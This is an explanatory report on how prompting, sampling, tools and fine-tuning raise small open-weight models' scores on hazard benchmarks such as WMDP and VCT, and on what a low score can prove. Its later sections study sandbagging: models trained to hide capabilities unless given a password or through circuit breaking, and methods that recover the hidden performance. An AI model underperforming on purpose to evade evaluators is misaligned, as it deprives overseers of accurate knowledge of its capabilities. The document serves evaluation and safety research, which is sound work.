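# How elicitation changes small language models' scores on dangerous-capability evaluations

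## Small models, hazard tests and elicitation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model knows or can do things that could help a person cause severe harm. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers run these evaluations on language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The result is usually the percentage of questions the model answered correctly or of tasks it completed.

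A model's percentage score on a test depends on both the model and how the evaluator ran the test. The prompt may or may not include worked examples, the model may have room to reason in writing or have to answer at once, and it may get one attempt or fifty. Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to get a model's best performance. Under-elicitation means the model scored lower than it could have with a better prompt or set-up. The elicitation gap is the size of this shortfall. If a model scores 40% under a given set-up and 55% under the best known set-up, the gap is 15 percentage points.

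A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. There is no agreed upper limit for a "small" model, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the word for one with 32 billion parameters. A practical cutoff is about 10 billion, because a model below that size fits on a laptop, a phone or a single consumer graphics card. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, or 4 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per parameter, as hobbyists routinely do.

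Many small models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer gives up by releasing a model this way. The provider of a closed model can filter inputs and outputs, block malicious users, or withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than the tests suggested. A developer can do none of this with copies on other people's computers. A mistakenly low score therefore does more damage when the weights are open, because the developer cannot correct the error after release and people with copies have unlimited time to try the set-ups that the evaluator skipped.

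### Two hazard tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The first version had 4,157 questions. The current version has 3,668, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry (Pan and Wang, *ICCU*, 2026; *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, 2026). A model that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

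A public list of questions about building weapons would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues collected questions on knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. A harmless question in the same format would ask which of four organelles makes most of an animal cell's ATP. The cybersecurity questions depend less on this kind of recall. In the first version, about two thirds of them concerned finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and many of those require the model to read code or network traffic.

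There is partial evidence on how closely WMDP, a proxy benchmark, tracks dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and later tested two models on them, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Each model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is a good sign for the biology questions, though only two models were tested. The cybersecurity questions seem to be a weaker proxy. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a hand check of 128 of them, which found that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge at all. A model can also guess the answers to some WMDP questions from the options alone.

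According to Li and colleagues, a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps, but a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. The inference from a low score holds only if the test brought out whatever the model knew.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is closer to laboratory work. Its 322 questions concern experiments that have gone wrong. Some need an image; the text-only subset that Meta ran has 101 questions. In the multiple-response form that developers report, the model must select all the correct statements from a list and no incorrect ones. A harmless equivalent might describe a school experiment in which DNA should form visible bands in a gel, but no bands appear, not even those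 of the reference sample. The statements could be that the student forgot the stain, that the current ran so long that everything left the gel, and that the student's own DNA was too dilute. The first two would explain the result, but the third would not, because the reference sample's bands are missing too.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scoring rule for VCT and two related tests. If *S*ᵢ is the set of correct statements for question *i* and *Ŝ*ᵢ is the set the model selects, then

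Accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*Ŝ*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ],

where *N* is the number of questions and the bracket counts 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit. With four statements there are 15 possible selections, leaving aside the empty one, so a blind guess succeeds about 7% of the time, and with longer lists it hardly ever does. Meta puts human experts at 22%. A VCT score of 20% and a WMDP score of 20% thus mean quite different things: the first is near expert level and the second is below chance.

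Neither test measures whether anyone could cause harm with the model's help, and a score on either is only partial evidence of whether the model would help someone succeed in the laboratory. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) classes WMDP's biology part as a test of knowledge and VCT as a test of applied capability, which is closer to laboratory work. It distinguishes both from tests of refusal and from uplift studies, which compare people who have AI assistance with people who do not. In one randomised trial it describes, novices attempted virology-related laboratory procedures with or without models from mid-2025. The assisted group did not do significantly better overall, although there were signs of gains on some steps. So many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

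### Ways of changing the set-up

The easiest method is to change the phrasing of the question, the layout of the options, or the system prompt, which is a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Meta tried several system prompts on its Code World Model and got the best chemistry and biology results without one. Few-shot prompting puts several solved examples before the real question to show the model what kind of answer the evaluator wants. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, either because the prompt tells it to or because it was trained to.

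Repeated sampling means drawing many answers to the same question, and its effect depends on how the evaluator uses them. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer. Best-of-n keeps the answer that a selector, often another model, rates highest. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, even if no one could tell which one. Meta used pass@10 for its hacking exercises, where success is obvious, and reported average accuracy for its biology and chemistry questions.

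Retrieval gives the model documents to consult, and tools let it search, calculate or run code. An open-book test supplies text that contains the answer, while a closed-book test withholds it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. This can bring out what the model already knows or teach it something new, and a higher score afterwards does not show which happened.

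### Why a score comes out low

A low score has three possible causes. The simplest is that the model's parameters don't contain the information, so rewording the prompt won't produce it. Giving the model a document or training it further may supply the information, but the evaluator is then measuring a different system.

Refusal is another cause. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and most of the Llama 3 models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested complied with fewer than 5% of openly dangerous ones. Models rarely refuse WMDP questions because they look like exam questions. Meta counted refusals from only one of the four models it ran on the biology and chemistry parts, at 0.6% and 1.7% respectively. The effect is harder to see on VCT, where Reflection AI marks any response that does not match the reference answer as incorrect, whether it is a refusal or a mistake.

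The remaining cause is that the model can answer correctly but the test fails to elicit the answer. Sometimes the fault is a trivial formatting problem. The prompt in the software that Reflection AI used asked for the word ANSWER followed by a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring program treated their clear answers as missing until the evaluators stripped the sign out. Meta had a similar problem with two models that sometimes formatted their multiple-choice answers badly, so it used another language model to extract the intended choice. An attentive evaluator can find faults like these because they leave traces, but it is harder to notice that a model would have answered correctly with three examples in the prompt, or with a page of reasoning first. One safeguard is a positive control, in which the evaluator tries the elicitation method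 on a model known to have the capability and checks that the method reveals it.

There is a way of scoring multiple-choice questions that takes refusal out of the result. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and before each token it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Dombrowski and colleagues did not wait for the model to write anything. They read off the probabilities of the four answer letters as the first token of the reply and took the largest:

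answer = the letter ℓ in {A, B, C, D} for which P(ℓ | question) is highest.

Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on words that begin a refusal, 6% on B and 1% on each of the other letters. If it were generating text freely, it would almost always refuse. The scorer ignores the refusal words, compares the probabilities of the four letters and records B. Li and colleagues scored WMDP in the same way, and used a standard software package to keep the wording constant because models are sensitive to it. Cloze scoring, a related method, never shows the options together and rates each answer by the probability the model assigns to its text.

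Letter-probability scoring is fast, and the probabilities are always available for models with open weights. However, it scores the model's answer before the model can write out any working, so it can mark a model wrong on a question it would otherwise get right. This matters most for questions that need calculation or careful reading of code. The method also can't be used for questions that call for a written answer. It deals with refusal but not with other ways a test can underestimate a model's knowledge.

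### Default scores by model size

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this scoring to five sizes of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose steadily from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. Undoing the models' refusal training left the scores nearly unchanged, so refusal was not lowering them.

The bottom of that range is surprisingly high. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 55% corresponds to knowing 40% of the answers, and 85% to knowing 80%. This estimate is crude because real models have partial knowledge and can rule out options, but it suggests that a model small enough for a phone knows about half as much as a model 400 times its size, at least on the material this test samples.

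Later measurements show the same general pattern. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports new scores for several widely used open models, three of them small. Meta tested larger models, allowing up to 65,536 output tokens per answer.

| Model | Parameters | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | about 55% | – | Dombrowski and colleagues |
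| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 62.3% | 39.5% | *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* |
| Zephyr 7B | 7 billion | 64.5% | 44.6% | *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 69.8% | 44.2% | *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* |
| Code World Model | 32 billion | 78.1% | 63.6% | Meta |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 81.5% | 60.1% | *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* |
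| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 86.3% | 61.4% | Meta |

The small models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores probably understate the capabilities of small models available for download at the end of 2026. Cybersecurity scores have risen considerably among models of roughly the same size. Li and colleagues measured 45.8% for Yi 34B, a model from 2023, while the two 32-billion-parameter models in the table scored above 60%, although differences in set-up may account for part of the rise. Amazon (2026) reports a similar trend in chemistry, where its Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71%, compared with 66% for Nova Premier, an earlier, higher-tier model.

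On VCT, Meta's Code World Model scored 23.8% and gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%. Neither model is small, but Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters, scored level with the human experts. These figures are rough because VCT has only 101 questions. Meta's 95% confidence intervals extend six to eight points either side of the score on VCT, compared with about two points on the WMDP biology questions. A five-point rise in a model's VCT score after a prompt change could therefore be chance. To find out, the evaluator would need to compare the two runs question by question or repeat them many times.

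## What a low score can show in theory

Developers often use a low score as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), many safety cases depend on the premise that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it did not show in testing. The reasoning is that a model with the capability would very probably have scored higher than the tested model did.

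Concluding from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous capability assumes that a model with the capability would have scored higher. That assumption fails if the prompt or tools suit the model badly, if there are so few questions that bad luck could explain the result, or if the questions are a poor sample of what a person planning harm would need. Users can also retrain their copies of an open-weight model, so the model they end up with may differ from the one the evaluator tested.

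### The miss rate

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a capability after it has scored low:

P(capable | low) = P(low | capable) × P(capable) / [P(low | capable) × P(capable) + P(low | incapable) × P(incapable)]

P(capable) is the prior, the probability before the test that the model is capable. P(low | capable) is the test's miss rate, the share of capable models that score low.

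Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 out of 1,000 models have some dangerous capability, a prior of 20%. Of the 800 incapable models, 760 (95%) score low, and the rest score high by luck or by guessing well. A light test, perhaps a single prompt with no worked examples, misses half of the capable models, so 100 of the 860 models with low scores, or about 12%, are capable. A thorough test misses only a tenth of the capable models, so 20 of the 780 models with low scores, or about 2.6%, are capable.

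The table repeats the calculation for other invented priors and miss rates, again with 95% of incapable models scoring low.

| Prior chance of capability | After a low score, miss rate 10% | Miss rate 50% | Miss rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 34.5% | 48.6% |

With a miss rate of 90%, a low score barely changes the starting estimate. How often incapable models score low matters much less. If 80% of them did so instead of 95%, a low score on the light test in the original example would leave a 13.5% probability that the model is capable. If 99% did, the probability would be 11.2%. How much a low score shows therefore depends mainly on the miss rate and the starting estimate.

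A model can score 40% on a benchmark because it knows little, or because it knows a lot but was given an unsuitable prompt. We therefore can't determine the miss rate from the score alone. Estimating it requires positive controls, which the experiments in the next section provide.

How much a second test helps depends on whether it misses the same models as the first. If two light tests each missed half of the capable models for unrelated reasons, only a quarter of those models would score low on both, and two low scores would bring the probability in the example down to about 6.5%. But tests that share a prompt template or a scoring program will tend to miss the same models. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second low score adds almost no information.

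### Chance and sample size

Sampling error is the easiest part of the uncertainty to calculate. Suppose a model fails every one of *n* independent trials. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of such a run of failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. After ten failures, it could be as high as 26% by the exact formula, or 30% by the approximation.

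A 3% success rate may still matter to someone who can try many times. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts (pass@k with k = 100) is about 95%, which is useful to anyone who can recognise a success. The trials must also be independent samples of the tasks the evaluator wants to know about, because a hundred attempts at one task bound the success rate only on that task.

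On multiple-choice tests a model hardly ever scores zero, because it can guess. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This comes to about 5 percentage points either side of a score near 50% for the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP, and just under 3 points for the 1,273 biology questions.

Filtering a benchmark can leave too few questions for a precise estimate. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite WMDP's chemistry questions as open-ended requests, to see how often commercial models would comply. They kept only the 39 requests that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half, but with so few requests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66%.

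These calculations describe the model under one set-up, with one prompt, one set of tools and one scoring rule. More questions or attempts will narrow the range for that set-up, but they provide no evidence about what the model would do under a different one.

A case from 2024 shows how far a model's score can be from its actual ability. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark included exercises on buffer overflows, a type of memory error in software. The model received the source code of a small program and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored 0.05 out of 1. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran the original prompt and got 0.02 on a single attempt. Taking the best of 20 attempts raised this only to 0.20, and every success was partial, worth half a point. They expected the score to level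 off at around 0.50 with more attempts.

They then let the same model reason in writing, look through the code, run Python scripts, use a debugger and submit an answer for automatic checking, in up to 16 steps. It scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 when allowed ten. They could not have predicted these scores by taking more samples with the original prompt.

### Whether a test can set an upper bound

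Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the GPT-4 Turbo result as their main example in arguing that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much. When a model fails, they argue, there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluator has elicited its full capability. Someone may later find a better prompt, build better tools or train the model further, and the model may then succeed.

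They add that language models can pick up a skill from examples or instructions in the prompt. A model that falls just short on each part of a dangerous task might gain what it lacks this way, and it is hard to predict from its failures whether it could.

The buffer-overflow result is an extreme case. Barnett and Thiergart also simplify it slightly by describing the scores as the share of vulnerabilities exploited, since the scores include partial credit. Gains on the benchmark's other memory exercises were smaller. Glazunov and Brand first added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, which alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found that some of the exercises had an unintended easy solution. With that solution removed, the new set-up raised the score from 0.26 to 0.32 on one attempt and from 0.32 to 0.55 over 20 attempts.

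Among the smaller models Glazunov and Brand tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the new set-up on the buffer-overflow exercises, scoring 0.21 over 20 attempts compared with 0.19 under the original prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26. The transcripts suggested to Glazunov and Brand that the smaller models were held back because the prompt never said that the task was to exploit a vulnerability. When they added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose to as much as 0.72. A set-up that elicits a large model's best performance can therefore still under-elicit a smaller one. They also thought that smaller models had trouble carrying out a long chain of tool calls without a mistake. If so, the complexity of the set-up may itself lower the score.

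Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot establish an upper bound, if that means certainty, because no finite set of tests can rule out a method that nobody has tried. They also write that failing to find a capability is not strong evidence that the model lacks it, but this does not hold for every test. In the invented example, a low score on the thorough test cut the probability that the model had the capability from 20% to 2.6%, which is strong evidence by most standards. It is hard to know whether a real test has a miss rate as low as 10%, particularly when the relevant misses include capabilities that only methods invented after the test would reveal. Such misses matter most for open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall.

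Barnett and Thiergart take a milder position on misuse than on AI systems that act on their own. People can misuse only the capabilities they can elicit, so evaluators need to be better at elicitation than the people they are worried about, but they don't need to find everything a model could do. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not states. They also suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it. Releasing the weights removes most of these advantages and puts attackers on "essentially the same footing as the evaluators".

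States are probably less of a worry than amateurs for small models. Barnett and Thiergart note that a sophisticated group may find it easier to pursue its aims directly than to spend effort on a model that does not much exceed human abilities, unless the model allows large-scale automation. Amateurs are more likely to benefit from a small model, and they don't have to be good at elicitation if they can download an improved version or copy a published method.

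Bowen and colleagues, writing three months later, accept that tests may seriously underestimate a model. Their answer is to treat scores as lower bounds and keep a conservative safety margin when deciding what to do. This is sensible advice, but they do not say how large the margin should be. In symbols, a model passes if

*s* + *e* + *g* < *T*,

where *s* is the measured score, *e* the sampling error, *g* an allowance for under-elicitation and *T* the score at which the evaluator would start to worry.

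In a case study, Bowen and colleagues suppose for illustration that a score of 60% on WMDP's chemistry questions is unacceptably high. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 45% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55%, and they say that on this assumption both might be safe even with open weights, though they stress that the figures are not definitive safety assessments. Allowing about 5 points for sampling error leaves a margin for under-elicitation of about 10 points for Gemini and none for Claude.

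A margin of 10 points may be plenty for a multiple-choice test on which better prompting adds two or three, but it would have been far too small for GPT-4 Turbo, which gained 66 points on the buffer-overflow exercises. To choose *g*, the evaluator has to know roughly how much the score could rise, which is close to the problem that Barnett and Thiergart raised. Stating a margin makes the evaluator's assumption explicit, so other people can dispute it, but the evaluator still needs a way to estimate the possible rise. The rules discussed later, for deciding when an evaluator has done enough elicitation, are attempts to provide one.

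### Small size as evidence

A model's small size might also strengthen the inference from a low score. A model with few parameters can store only a limited amount of information, so it may have no room for specialised hazardous knowledge. If so, a low score on a light test would merely confirm what we already expected from its size.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store by training them from scratch on invented biographies containing facts such as birth dates and employers. Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model must hold to recall them as accurately as it did. (One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options.) Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Compressing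 the trained models to eight bits per parameter did not reduce their capacity, but compressing them to four, a format hobbyists often use, reduced it to 0.7 bits of information per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by a different method. They trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memory. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They describe this as a lower bound on capacity, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. The models had at most about 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with billions of parameters is a long extrapolation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on another family of models and got only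 about 0.8 bits per parameter.

The table applies these figures to a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Total for 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 14.4 billion bits (1.8 gigabytes) |
| Facts seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 8 billion bits (1 gigabyte) |
| Facts seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 4 billion bits (0.5 gigabytes) |
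| Random data, another model family (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 3.2 billion bits (0.4 gigabytes) |
| Four-bit compression (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.7 | 2.8 billion bits (0.35 gigabytes) |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together total 20.5 billion words and contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits per word. At that rate, a hundred specialist textbooks of 200,000 words each would contain about 14 million bits. This is less than 0.2% of the 8 billion bits that a 4-billion-parameter model could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

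Real models have less room for facts than these experiments suggest, because they must also learn grammar, reasoning and much else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the space left for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude below the raw parameter count. If that space were a hundred times smaller than the 8 billion bits above, the hundred textbooks would still fit, but they would take up 17% of it.

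Some estimates of what a model can learn in practice are much lower. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that capacity grows in proportion to model size, and concluded that memorising all public facts would be very hard for a model of ordinary size. It estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise the database Wikidata in 100 passes through the data. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) objects that the measurements behind this estimate came from 50 to 200 passes, while capacity levels off only at around 1,000. Too little training makes capacity look smaller than it is. In any case, a user planning harm needs only one narrow body of knowledge, not all of Wikidata.

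A limit on the total a model can store also doesn't determine which facts it has stored. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the proportions. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% or less of the training text, but 80% of them when they made up 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same kind of jump. Longer training helped little below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

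Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. Training reduces the model's overall prediction error, so limited capacity goes first to whatever reduces the error most per bit. The model may not store a set of rare facts until the facts become more frequent or the model gets bigger. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a related effect when they diluted useful text with seven times as much junk. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for those facts fell twentyfold, but only twofold if a marker preceded the useful text.

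These results partly support the argument from size, since a small model may lack a whole body of rare knowledge that a larger model trained on the same text has. But two 4-billion-parameter models can differ just as sharply if one was trained on more scientific papers, so an evaluator cannot tell from the parameter count alone whether a model has that knowledge.

The best evidence for using size comes from real models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) gave 201 models about 1,300 factual questions, from well-known facts to very obscure ones, such as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Among 93 open-weight models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so a model with 4 billion parameters would on average score about 32 points below one with 400 billion. Newer models did no better than older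 ones of the same size.

An early version of the work had serious faults. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, flagged about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and found an undocumented scoring step that inflated small models' results. After these corrections, the size estimates for closed models no longer held, but recall of obscure facts still showed no improvement at a fixed model size in every variation the critics tried. Bojie Li has since revised the scoring and the question set.

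So size does predict how many obscure facts a model can recall. It is a much weaker guide to whether the model knows a particular hazardous fact:

- Models of the same size vary a lot. To cover the true size 90% of the time, an estimate based on a model's score has to allow for an error of about threefold in either direction.
- Recall depends on how often text states the particular fact. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fits recall in four model families with a curve that combines model size with the frequency of the topic. Knowledge that appears in many textbooks is within reach of small models, and a model with 1 billion parameters already gets about 55% on WMDP's biology questions.
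- Refusals can look like ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% on Bojie Li's questions and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73%, but on one tier of obscure questions the newer model refused 85% of the time and the older one 15%.
- Reasoning does improve at a fixed size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, open-weight models of a given size gained about 2 points per month. A troubleshooting test such as VCT draws on reasoning as well as recall, so results from older small models may say little about newer ones.

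Bayes' rule accounts for a model's size through the prior. If an evaluator had good reason to lower the prior from 20% to 5% because a model was small, a low score on the light test in the invented example would leave a probability of 2.7%. That is about what the thorough test leaves from a prior of 20%, so the lower prior would save a great deal of work. But the measurements that link size to knowledge come mostly from light tests. Bojie Li, for example, asked each question with one standard prompt and did not repeat the runs. If such prompts under-elicit small models more than large ones, as the original prompt did with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same error will make both the prior and the score too low, and the evaluator will wrongly treat them as separate evidence.

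## Experiments on models whose knowledge is known in advance

Evaluators can't measure an elicitation method's miss rate on ordinary models, because there is no independent record of what those models can do. The only direct check is to try the method on models known to have the capability. Evaluators also need models known to lack it, to check that the method doesn't raise the score by supplying the missing knowledge.

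Researchers have made models that hide a capability by first measuring it and then training the model to hide it. They have also made models that lack the knowledge, by training them from scratch on text that leaves the subject out.

### Models that hide a capability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. With the password, the experimenters could measure what a model can do. They then tried to get the same performance without it, as an evaluator who did not know about the password would have to.

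They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count as reasonable. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate single French words into English may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary in the prompt.

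For their coding experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model and Pythia-1B, a much weaker model with 1 billion parameters. They collected 3,837 programming problems that GPT-4 could solve, then fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on two sets of examples. When the prompt contained the password, the example answer came from a strong version of the same model. Otherwise, it came from Pythia-1B, which they had first trained to make a real attempt at such problems. The resulting model wrote code about as badly as Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password.

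On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, required more demonstrations, but still only a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter does, and is harder to memorise.

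The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model scored higher than Llama 7B but well below its own score with the password, however many demonstrations were used. On a task that asked models to explain the fault in a piece of code, even good demonstrations left the locked model far below its score with the password, probably because it could not imitate their style well. Evaluators of small models can now get demonstrations from much stronger models, although those models may refuse to write them on hazardous subjects.

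Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that the experimenters had never locked unlocked much less. An evaluator who trains only on harmless questions to avoid handling dangerous material may therefore uncover little if the model hides only its hazardous knowledge.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to check answers but no good demonstrations. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in finding faults in code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to learn from. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on models that already succeed occasionally,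 and an evaluator who sees no successes can't rely on it.

### Prompting compared with training

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues built a benchmark of elicitation methods, *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They released password-locked versions of small models, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, that hide knowledge tested by WMDP unless given the password. They also made a harder version with circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of chosen inputs. When the password is missing, a circuit-broken model's internal processing changes along with its answer, whereas an ordinary password lock may affect only the final answer.

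*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the benchmark's findings and retests several of them. Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden multiple-choice performance. Activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal state while it runs, failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models could not write the code.

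In their own experiments, Le and colleagues locked eleven models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, eight of them below 10 billion, using school science questions. They report the share of the hidden performance that each method brought back:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% on average for each of the eleven models. A figure above 100% means the trained model did better than it had with its password. Adding random noise to the parameters, a method others had proposed for exposing hidden abilities, recovered at most 3%.

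Le and colleagues also found that steering can work if it sets one component of the model's internal state to the value that component has when the model answers honestly. Earlier attempts had instead shifted the state in the right direction. The new method recovered 94% to 101% on their own eleven models. On WMDP questions, using the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99% for the chat version of Mistral 7B, 94% for the base version and 44% for Gemma 2 9B. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports full recovery from a similar edit in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which hid their abilities in four different ways.

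However, the method needs examples of the model answering honestly, and Le and colleagues obtained most of theirs by using the password. When they did not use it at all, recovery on hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%. An evaluator of a real model has no password, so the lower figure is more realistic.

Circuit breaking resisted nearly every elicitation method. In the version that Le and colleagues built, even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. The model still had the capability, since it scored within 4 percentage points of the original when given the password. In the released circuit-broken model, letter-probability scoring overstated how much capability a person could have got out of the model. Steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when judged by the answer letter alone. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and steering recovered only 35%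 of the gap in a usable form.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard methods on the locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. In one of these methods, prefilling, the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply so that it starts out committed to a correct answer. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly, with the fine-tuning and noise figures averaged over five runs.

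| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Random noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning, small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning, all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

No method in the table did best on all four models. On the circuit-broken base model, worked examples gave a score of 27%, close to guessing on a four-option test, while prefilling gave 61%. An evaluator who tried only worked examples would have underestimated the model, and could have avoided this by trying several low-effort methods and keeping the highest score. On the circuit-broken chat model, none of these methods scored above 34%. Another method that Niyigaba and colleagues developed, which adjusts a small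 set of the model's internal components, reached 39%.

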